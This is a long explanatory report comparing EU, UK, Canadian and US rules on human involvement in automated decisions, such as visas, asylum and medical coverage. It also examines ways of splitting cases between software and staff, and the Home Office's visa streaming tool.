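Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An authorising law must contain safeguards, and a visa office wanting to automate refusals would normally need such a law.

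The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule by having someone sign at the end. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it only outlined its method, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

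The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell the woman how it had calculated her score, and the lender couldn't tell her because it didn't know. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so people don't have to object before it protects them.

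The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application with a poor score. Nobody yet knows whether a refusal rate of 70% would meet the "strongly" standard. In the invented visa office, officers who override only 5% of flags follow the software in 95% of flagged cases. This suggests that they defer to it, because about half of the flags are wrong. The same figure would prove little if the flags were nearly always right.

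The office could reply that it produces its own flags, whereas SCHUFA was a separate company. The court's worry that people could lose protection when one organisation scores them and another makes the decision would then carry less weight. But the court also read the word "decision" broadly, so the office would be unwise to rely on this argument.

In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that human intervention "risks being reduced to a formal rather than meaningful safeguard".

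EU governments seem to have resisted the first change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that their first compromise text appeared to drop it. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where the governments negotiate, also appears to keep the rule worded as a right, while accepting the Commission's point about contracts.

None of this is law yet. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can't start until the European Parliament has a position too, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Parliament should settle its position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies, as the court interpreted it in the SCHUFA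 case.

### What counts as meaningful in Britain

Britain has already rewritten its version. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have replaced the old Article 22:

- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.
- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data.
- Article 22C requires safeguards: the organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, let her obtain human intervention and let her contest the result.
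- Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide the safeguards. To automate a decision that uses sensitive data, they need the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision. This stricter rule covers most medical decisions, because they use health data, and most asylum claims, because they usually concern the applicant's ethnicity, religion, politics or sexuality.

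*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) describes how to apply the test. It is guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which updated the draft on 31 March and had it still in draft in June. Under the draft, a reviewer should consider the case while she can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. She should take the relevant data into account and have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks.

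The reviewer has to do this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to consider how much the decision relies on profiling (software's evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour), because reviewers often find a profile hard to explain or challenge.

Under this test, the physician's advance review in phase one of the Utah prescription pilot could count as meaningful involvement. In phases two and three, physicians review renewals only afterwards, so in Britain each renewal would count as solely automated. The later reviews might still catch dangerous errors, but they would not change how the law classifies the original decision.

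Organisations often mislabel automated decisions as decision support, and the ICO has found employers doing this. For example, an employer might say that a manager chooses whom to hire, even though software has already rejected most of the applicants without the manager seeing them. The manager is meaningfully involved in choosing from the shortlist but has no part in the rejections.

The ICO's examples of decisions with legal effects include both approving and refusing a visa, so an office can't assume that only its automated refusals matter. But not every automated step is a decision under the draft. If a business refuses certain payment cards under a rule that a person set, the person made the decision. By this logic, software that returns every application without a passport number might be applying a human decision, while software that assesses whether the applicant is likely to overstay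 would be making its own.

The Home Office's asylum summaries are harder to classify. A summary contains no conclusion about whether the applicant deserves protection, so it probably isn't a decision in the ICO's sense. The caseworker makes the decision and has full authority over it. But if she reads only the summary, it is doubtful that she has taken the relevant data into account. The applicant's legal rights could therefore depend on whether she opens the transcript, which the applicant has no way of knowing.

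### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. The provider builds in the oversight measures it can and tells the deployer which others to arrange.

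Article 14 then describes what the system must enable the person overseeing it to do. Take an officer who uses a high-risk system to assess visa applications:

- **Understand and monitor it.** She must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly. If it often misreads handwritten bank statements, she needs to know that.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The Act singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions.
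- **Interpret its output.** A score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance that the applicant will overstay, or only that she ranks above 80% of other applicants.
- **Depart from it.** The officer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any case, or decide not to use the system at all.
- **Stop it.** She must be able to interrupt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

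When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The waiver could remove the second check where a mistaken match is especially serious.

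Article 26 in turn requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, though "support" could reasonably include it.

These rules are weak because they concern only what a person is able to do. A visa officer can have a well-designed override button and never press it. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to make each decision, so a system could satisfy it and still produce decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR, which means an office has to check both laws.

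The Act lists systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, including those that assess the reliability of evidence. It also lists systems that assess the security, health or irregular migration risk of people entering the EU. In healthcare, the list includes emergency patient triage, eligibility for essential public healthcare services, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance. It doesn't clearly include a private insurer's refusal to pay for a particular operation. The Act usually covers diagnostic software separately, as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

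Listed systems are exempt if they don't materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. If an EU country adopted the British asylum summariser, its provider might well claim this exemption. The claim would be plausible for software that puts documents in date order, but much weaker for software that chooses which parts of an interview the caseworker reads first. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption, so it would be hard to claim for a tool that sorts applicants by predicted risk.

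None of these duties apply yet. Those for listed uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but on 13 May EU governments confirmed a deal to change the Act, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that the postponement has been in force since July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as visa and asylum systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Governments had backed these dates in their negotiating position, described in CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*. A hospital buying software now will probably still be using it when the rules take effect, so it makes sense to put the Article 14 requirements in the contract.

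### Checking flags at the border

EU law on airline passenger data is more specific about what must happen after software flags a passenger. Airlines send booking records to national units, whose software compares them with police databases and with preset criteria for terrorism and serious crime. The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged this scheme. In June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld it, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

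Officials must review each match individually by non-automated means. Each country has to give them clear and objective criteria, partly so that similar matches get similar treatment and officials can detect discrimination. If the result of the human review differs from the software's, the authorities must give preference to the human result.

The court also ruled out machine learning systems that could change the criteria or their weights without human review. Officials might be unable to work out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make their check much less useful. The passenger might also be unable to challenge the result effectively in court.

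The court had figures from 2018 and 2019 to support its concern. Individual review found that the software had wrongly matched at least five out of every six people it flagged. This is the same base-rate problem as in the invented visa office, but more extreme, because very few airline passengers are terrorists or serious criminals.

The ruling concerns passenger data, so it doesn't automatically govern every visa system. But ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation, would also send matches to officials. A national office preparing for ETIAS could sensibly adopt the same standards by giving reviewers written criteria, explaining each flag in terms they can understand, and letting their conclusions take priority over the automated result.

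### When the stakes require a person

Canada's federal government bases its rule on how much harm a decision could do. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that either assist or replace an official's judgement, so adding an officer doesn't take a system outside it. The department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels:

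| Level | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software or a person |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software or a person |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

An advantage of this approach is that an office can establish the level before it uses the system and doesn't have to argue later about whether an officer's review was real. But the department answers the questions itself and has an interest in a low score, though experts must review systems at level II and above. The rule on final decisions also sets few standards for how well the person decides.

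IRCC, Canada's immigration department, rated its sorting of overseas visitor visa applications at level II. At that level, the directive would let software make the final decision. Officers make it instead because the department chose that policy, which it could change without breaching the directive's rule on final decisions. Whether level II is right also depends on the reason for the visit, because a refused tourist can usually apply again, but a new application may come too late for someone whose father is dying.

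### Doctors and insurers in the United States

American rules separate software that advises doctors from software that helps insurers decide what to pay for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, but since 2016 the law has exempted some software that supports health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signals. It must use medical information to support professionals or make recommendations to them. Professionals must also be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they treat a patient.

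The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, and show the professional what is missing or unusual in the patient's information. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to pass, because the professional has no time to check it. The revision also relaxed an earlier position. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

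If software that warns a physician about steroids for a diabetic patient shows the diabetes diagnosis and the guideline behind the warning, she can check both, and the software may be exempt. If it shows only a risk score from a model that nobody can explain to her, it probably isn't. Software that reads mammograms is a device because it analyses images, however carefully the radiologist checks its results. A chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption either.

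If software fails the test, the FDA can regulate it as a device, but failing doesn't ban it. The test concerns whether a doctor could check the software's recommendation, so it can't show whether she does when she is busy. The exemption therefore replaces some public oversight of the software with a doctor's opportunity to check its recommendations, which is worthwhile only if doctors do check them.

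Decisions about coverage depend more on insurance law, and several states allow only people to deny it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that judgement, considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software's conclusions must also reflect those individual circumstances and may not be based solely on data about groups.

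Texas bars companies that review treatment requests from using automated systems, even in part, to make a denial. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on recommendations from any other source. Arizona's wording is useful because it covers how the reviewer decides as well as who the reviewer is. Checking compliance would still require looking at how long the director spends on each file and when she overrides recommendations.

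Texas and Arizona are both in WISeR, the Medicare pilot, but these state insurance laws don't govern Medicare because it is a federal programme. Medicare patients in the pilot depend on the federal requirement that a clinician review each denial. Two neighbours with the same bad knee and the same kind of software behind the decision can therefore have different protection if one has Medicare and the other has private insurance.

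### When a person's involvement removes the safeguards

The rules on solely automated decisions work fairly well when the human review is a sham, because a reviewer's signature alone doesn't remove the safeguards, but less well when the software steers a competent reviewer.

Suppose software flags three inconsistencies in an asylum applicant's account before a caseworker reviews the claim. The caseworker has full power to grant the claim and spends an hour on it, reading the whole transcript. She sees inconsistencies throughout and refuses the claim. Her involvement would probably pass the ICO's test, even if two of the flagged inconsistencies came from an interpreter's mistake and she would have granted the claim without the warning.

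The applicant would then have no rights under Article 22C. Samiul Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the article's safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. (This is a different Huq from the one who argued against a general right to a human decision.) If the software had refused the claim alone, the applicant would have had a right to information about the decision and to human intervention. An office can therefore reduce its duties by adding a good reviewer, even if the software still largely determines the result.

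Some of this is reasonable, because a right to human intervention adds little if a person has already considered the case carefully. But information about the software is just as useful to the applicant when an officer is involved, and if anything more so, because the officer's signature hides the software's influence.

Data protection law still requires accurate and fair use of personal data, and public authorities must still respect human rights and equality law. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines the Home Office's tools under all these laws. It finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions or how far they discriminate. In September, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the wider legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and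 warned that some people harmed by AI would be unable to get redress.

The gap is narrower in the EU, where a court can treat a score as the decision if someone else relies heavily on it, and where Article 14 will cover many systems regardless of who decides. Britain may eventually take a broader view too. The Law Commission, which proposes legal reforms, has begun a project on automated decisions in the public sector. According to Local Government Lawyer, it defines these as decisions "using algorithmic processes and artificial intelligence", so the project could include decisions that also involve a person.

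### Knowing enough about the tool

For now, the most promising way to fill the British gap may be a case about grammar schools. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. The council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the new school year. The education secretary doubted it could do so in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate.

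The minister lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to proceed. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

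Samiul Huq argues that this duty of inquiry also applies when AI materially influences an official's decision. The official then needs information about the applicant and about the tool's reliability and suitability for the task. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the official's legal powers and on how, and how heavily, she relies on the tool. An officer who uses software to find a policy document needs to know less about it than one who uses a software-generated risk score to decide whom to refuse.

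*AI in local decision making old duties new risks*, from the law firm Browne Jacobson, similarly argues that a local council may have trouble defending a decision if it can't explain where the key inputs came from, why they are relevant or how good they are.

In the invented visa office, the duty would mean at least knowing that about half of the flags are wrong. In the asylum office, it would mean knowing how often summaries leave out important facts, and in which kinds of interview. A caseworker can't measure this herself, so the department would have to measure it and tell her the results. The Home Office's thorough checks during its pilot help its case, but relying on those results would be harder to defend now that it checks so few summaries.

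But the duty is weaker than it sounds, because courts leave authorities a lot of room. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* standard, after an earlier case. In *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case that helps applicants slightly more, the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is that she has the relevant information.

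Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the usual standard is enough. According to Samiul Huq, Craig wants a more demanding duty of inquiry when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely when fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can achieve this. If an authority relies substantially on a recommendation, information about the tool's reliability may be so central that deciding without it is irrational. Courts could then demand more inquiry without lowering the threshold for intervening.

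The difference would matter most if the Home Office had some evidence about a tool's errors, but not much. It could lose on either view if it had never measured them, and would probably win on either if it had tested the tool thoroughly on recent cases. But suppose it had run a small test a year ago, on an older version of the model and with few interviews through interpreters. A court applying the usual standard might accept that a reasonable department could be satisfied with that test. Under Craig's approach, a court could ask whether the test was good enough, given that a mistake might send someone back to persecution.

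Samiul Huq's argument is easier for a court to adopt because it requires no new standard. Craig's is better suited to asylum, where a weak check can have terrible consequences and the applicant can't do the testing herself. The two may differ less in practice than in theory, since British courts already examine decisions more closely when life or liberty is at risk. A recent case also suggests that the government has a heavier duty of inquiry in some immigration detention decisions, according to *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026).

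Neither approach helps an applicant who doesn't know that software was involved. She has to suspect it, bring a case and get the evidence. Public authorities have a duty of candour, which requires them to put the relevant facts before the court, and lawyers expect to use it. Cornerstone Barristers' presentation *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026) lists an "AI duty of candour" among the issues likely to affect public lawyers soon. But this duty arises in litigation, and most refused applicants never go to court.

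### The tests side by side

| Law | What determines whether it applies | What it requires of human involvement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | No real human part in a significant decision, or heavy reliance on an automated score | A contract, law or consent to permit the decision, with safeguards such as human intervention | In force; proposed changes not adopted |
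| EU: AI Act Article 14 | The system's purpose is high-risk | People able to understand, question, override and stop the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU: passenger-data ruling | Software matches an airline passenger | Individual human review of every match, which takes priority over the software's result | In force |
| UK: GDPR Articles 22A–22D | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest; stricter limits for sensitive data | In force since 5 February 2026; ICO guidance still a draft in June |
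| UK: *Tameside* duty | A public authority makes a decision | Reasonable inquiry, which Samiul Huq argues includes the tool's suitability and reliability | In force; its application to AI is still an argument |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal system assists or replaces an official's judgement | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | In force |
| US: FDA test for clinical software | Software advises health professionals | A professional able to review the basis independently, or possible regulation as a device | In force; guidance revised in January 2026 |
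| California: SB 1120 | A health plan or insurer uses software to review medical necessity | A licensed professional decides whether care is medically necessary | In force since January 2025 |

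## Dividing cases between software and staff

In the invented visa test, the office made the fewest errors when software decided the standard files and officers decided the unusual ones. A real office has to split its files before anyone knows the right answers. It can set a fixed rule about what software may decide, assign files by how confident the software is in each answer, or train a model to predict whether the software or an officer will do better. It can also have a person and the software judge every file separately, and bring in a second person when they disagree.

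### Approve but never refuse

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses the simplest rule, under which software may approve part of an application and an officer handles whatever it doesn't approve. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, the department began using two software models in 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated those models and added a third for all other countries. All three sort applications and approve the eligibility part of certain routine ones. For example, an application may count as routine if Canada has approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

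The rule still applied in February 2026, when the department published an AI strategy. In it, the department promises that "tools do not refuse or recommend refusing any applications", as quoted in CIC News' *Canada’s immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* (2026), and says that AI systems never run autonomously. But under at least one temporary measure, for Ukrainians seeking emergency travel, software made the final approval as well as approving eligibility, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

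This rule is easy to enforce, because any refusal not made by an officer is a breach. It also has people make the decisions in which a mistake hurts the applicant most. But it changes which files officers see. Suppose that the invented office has 10,000 applications, of which it should refuse 1,000, and that software approves 6,000, including 60 that it shouldn't. Officers then receive 4,000 files, of which 940 merit refusal, or almost one in four, compared with one in ten before. An officer who refuses that often may become more suspicious of everyone whose file reaches her. Training her not to treat a missing approval as evidence against the applicant won't change the share of her files that merit refusal.

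Past decisions can also affect how new applications are sorted. Someone whom Canada wrongly refused five years ago lacks the approval that could have made her next application routine. Software can also draw attention to reasons for refusal without recommending refusal. The government told Parliament that its systems also flag "potential risk factors" for officers to investigate, according to openparliament.ca (2024). New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study that describes automated triage as shaping outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal.

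The rule offers even less protection when there isn't enough for everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes software for humanitarian aid that may queue households for human review but never reject one. If the money runs out halfway down the queue, the remaining households get nothing, even though nobody rejected them.

### A confidence threshold

Software can instead decide every case it is confident about, including refusals, and hand over the rest. To set the cut-off, let *p* be the probability that the software is right about a case and *h* the probability that a person would be. Let *L* be the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. If the software decides, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. If a person decides, it is (1 − *h*)*L* + *c*. The person is the better choice when:

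(1 − *p*)*L* > (1 − *h*)*L* + *c*

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives the threshold rule, which is to send the case to a person when:

*p* < *h* − *c*/*L*

Suppose officers are right 92% of the time, a review costs £30 and an error costs £3,000. The threshold is 0.92 − £30/£3,000 = 0.91. If the software's confidence on a file is 85%, its decision has an expected cost of £450, compared with £270 for an officer's. At 95% confidence, the expected cost of the software's decision falls to £150.

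Higher stakes have a limited effect on the threshold, because officers make mistakes too. Even if an error cost £300,000, the threshold would stay just under 0.92. Lower stakes have a larger effect. If an error cost £60, the threshold would be 0.42, and no file would go to an officer, because software choosing between two answers should be at least 50% sure of the one it picks. An office can also use a score to decide how many people should look at a case, as in the Swedish mammography trial.

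The rule works only if the software is calibrated, meaning that its reported confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it reports 95% confidence on 1,000 files but gets only 850 right. Under the rule, the office leaves all of them to the software, and the 150 errors cost £450,000. Officers would have made 80 errors, at a total cost of £270,000 including their time. The office can detect this overconfidence only by comparing the reported confidence with results on files where it knows the right answer, and it usually doesn't know the right answer for visitors it refused.

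Good calibration on average can hide the same problem. Suppose the software correctly decides 97% of the 900 files with standard documents and 77% of the other 100, which have unusual documents. It is right 95% of the time overall, as it reports, but an officer should have decided all 100 unusual files.

The officers' 92% accuracy can also be misleading, because it is an average over all files and officers receive the hard ones. If they get only 80% of those right, the threshold for them should be 0.79, and some files that the office sends to officers would be better left to the software. The office should measure its officers' accuracy on the kind of files they would receive.

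A single cost for every error is also too crude for most visa work. Let *q* be the probability that the applicant qualifies, *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal and *A* the cost of a wrongful approval. Each option then has its own expected cost:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Software approves | (1 − *q*)*A* |
| Software refuses | *qR* |
| Officer decides | *c* + (1 − *h*)[*qR* + (1 − *q*)*A*] |

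If a wrongful refusal costs £9,000 and a wrongful approval £1,000, and the other figures stay the same, the software should approve anyone with more than about a 54% chance of qualifying, refuse anyone with less than about a 1.3% chance, and send everyone else to an officer. The single threshold of 0.91 would send officers many files that the software could approve at lower cost. It would also let the software refuse someone with a 9% chance of qualifying, at an expected cost of £810, compared with about £168 for an officer's decision.

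As *R* grows, the cut-off for automatic refusal shrinks towards zero. Canada's rule therefore roughly matches the result of this calculation for an office that considers wrongful refusals far worse than wrongful approvals. But the calculation assumes that officers wrongly refuse only 8% of qualified applicants. If the true share is much higher, sending applicants to an officer protects them much less.

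### Learning when to defer

The threshold rule treats officers as equally good at every kind of file. Suppose the software is 88% accurate on bank statements in an unfamiliar format and officers are 70% accurate, while on letters explaining family emergencies the software is 93% accurate and officers are 98%. With a threshold of 0.91, the office would send the bank statements to officers and leave the letters to the software, so each kind of file would go to the less accurate of the two.

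Learning to defer is meant to fix this by training a model on past cases to predict whether the person or the software will do better. The idea goes back to 1957, when C. K. Chow worked out which characters a reading machine should leave unidentified, but Chow's rule didn't consider how well a person would do instead. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained software to account for the strengths and weaknesses of whoever would receive the case. In their experiments with simulated decision-makers, this could make the whole system more accurate and fairer, even when the decision-makers were biased.

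*Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, describes the general form of this division. A gating function assigns each case to the machine or the person. The loss for that case is the loss of whichever one receives it, and can include a penalty for asking them. The aim of training is to find the predictor and gating function that together minimize the total loss.

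It is hard to train a model to divide cases well by counting errors directly. A small adjustment to the model usually changes no decisions, so the error count doesn't show which way to adjust it. Researchers therefore use a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) treats "ask the expert" as one more answer the model can give. Its surrogate loss leads to the best division of cases if there are enough data and the model is flexible enough. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) then found that this method's estimates of how often the expert was right could be badly wrong, and proposed a better-calibrated method.

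The best-known medical test used past cases from British breast screening, where two people normally read each mammogram and others settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built a system called CoDoC, which learned when to rely on a diagnostic model's score and when to defer to a clinician. It reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. But the clinicians had already made their decisions, so the study doesn't show how they would behave if they knew that software had handled the other cases.

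Interest in the method has grown since. Punzi and colleagues selected 63 papers on it, concentrating on software that sorts cases into categories because they consider generative AI too unpredictable and hard to explain for high-stakes decisions.

Learning to defer would be harder to use in visa offices than in hospitals, because training needs the correct answers as well as people's past answers. A gate trained on last year's officers may also work poorly with this year's. It could send officers 300 files one day and 3,000 the next, unless its designers limit the number. An applicant might reasonably ask why software decided her case when an officer decided her neighbour's. The office could honestly answer that the model predicted an officer would do worse on hers, but few people would find that satisfying.

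### Two judgements and a tiebreaker

A person and a machine can also judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision. If they disagree, a second person decides. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with a human vote in which a third person breaks the tie if the first two disagree.

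If everyone's mistakes are independent, the tree reaches the right answer in three ways. The first person and the machine are both right, or one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. With *h* and *p* as before, its accuracy is:

*hp* + *h*²(1 − *p*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*p*

In the earlier hospital example, the doctor alone was right 88% of the time and the machine 92%. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 96.0% for the vote among doctors. The tree needs about 118 readings by doctors per 100 cases, while the vote needs 221.

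Berger and colleagues then tried the tree on six sets of decisions that people had already made:

| Task | Cases | People | Tree's gain over the human vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images from a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, ordinary images | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Predicting rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
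| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree was more accurate than the human vote on every task, including votes among 15 people, and used between 28% and 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree on all six tasks. The formula is too optimistic because people and machines tend to find the same cases hard, and this overlap is even greater between people. In five of the datasets, people agreed with one another more than with the machine, even after allowing for chance agreement, so a second person is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

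The tree is therefore a good replacement for a panel of people, but it isn't a reason to add people to a machine that already decides better than they do. It also doesn't save work in an office where one officer decides each case, because that officer still reads every file and some files need a second officer. The results come from replaying recorded answers, and the people predicting rearrest were online workers, not judges. A real tiebreaker who knows that the machine and her colleague reached different answers might not judge the case independently.

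But the tree has a legal and practical advantage. The first person decides before seeing the machine's answer, so she can't copy it, and every final decision is one that at least one person reached. The office can also choose which errors to avoid by adjusting the threshold at which the machine outputs "refuse". If the machine never outputs it, any applicant the first officer approves gets a visa, and every refusal needs two officers. That is stricter than Canada's rule, which requires only one officer.

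### The British visa streaming tool

From 2015, Britain's Home Office used a streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red before an officer approved or refused them. Staff entered each application into the tool, which worked through a series of yes-or-no questions. Green meant low risk, amber meant medium risk or mixed evidence, and red meant that the applicant's circumstances made refusal more likely. The tool drew on data about past immigration abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas.

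The tool also used nationality. A ministerial authorisation, which lets officials discriminate by nationality in ways equality law would otherwise forbid, permitted extra scrutiny of some applicants. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), from the barristers who challenged the tool, people with "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores, and officials examined their applications more intensively and sceptically and took longer to decide them.

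The best evidence about how the tool worked comes from the official who inspects Britain's immigration system. Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, found that officers in Croydon were expected to decide 75 green visit applications a day, but only 35 amber or 25 red ones. Over a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that is six minutes for each green application and 18 for each red one. Amber and red applications could also get extra checks, such as a call to the applicant's employer.

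The results for visit visas in January and February 2017 followed the colours closely:

| Rating | Applications | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% |

These figures alone don't show that the tool influenced anyone. If it had correctly identified weak applications and officers had ignored it, red applicants would still have been refused more often. The colours were at best an uneven guide, because the pattern partly reversed for people applying to settle in Britain. Croydon approved 72% of red applications from this group but only 63% of amber ones.

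The way managers checked decisions is more worrying. They concentrated on decisions that departed from the rating, such as refusing a green application or approving a red one. Croydon had only five managers to check more than 3,600 of these decisions in those two months, about 3,100 of which were approvals of red applications. An officer who approved a red application could therefore expect a manager to look at her decision, whereas one who refused it would normally face only the office's general quality checks. This gave officers under pressure to meet a daily target an obvious reason to follow the rating.

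Managers told the inspectors that the rating was only an indicator of risk. But managers appeared to use the rating to defend particular decisions that the inspectors disputed. Bolt warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool". Years later, a Home Office manager told inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue".

The campaigners who challenged the tool also argued that its own results fed back into its ratings. This feedback loop can arise even if every officer is honest. Suppose that countries A and B each have 1,000 applicants, that the office should refuse 100 from each, and that the tool rates A red and B green. Officers examine A's applicants closely, so they correctly refuse 80 but wrongly refuse 90 others. They check B's applicants quickly, correctly refusing 40 and wrongly refusing 18. The recorded refusal rate is then 17% for A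 and about 6% for B, although the two groups were equally deserving. If the tool learns from those rates, it will keep rating A red.

Data on people who broke the rules after arriving would weaken this loop, because they don't depend on the officer's refusal. But those data have a similar problem if the authorities look harder for offenders from some countries than from others.

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, took the Home Office to court. They argued that the tool was racially discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). The government agreed to stop using it from 7 August, before any court ruled on the claims. Its lawyers promised to consider the use of nationality and the risk of unconscious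 bias when redesigning the tool, but said the redesign did not mean that the home secretary "accepts the allegations", as Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* reports.

The story is strong evidence that sorting can do harm, but it doesn't show how many refusals the ratings caused. An office could measure the effect of the colour itself by hiding the rating on a random half of its red applications and giving officers the same time and checks for both halves. If officers refused 51% of the applications with a visible rating and 43% of the others, the colour would account for the difference of eight percentage points. The office would need a separate comparison to measure the effect of the extra scrutiny.

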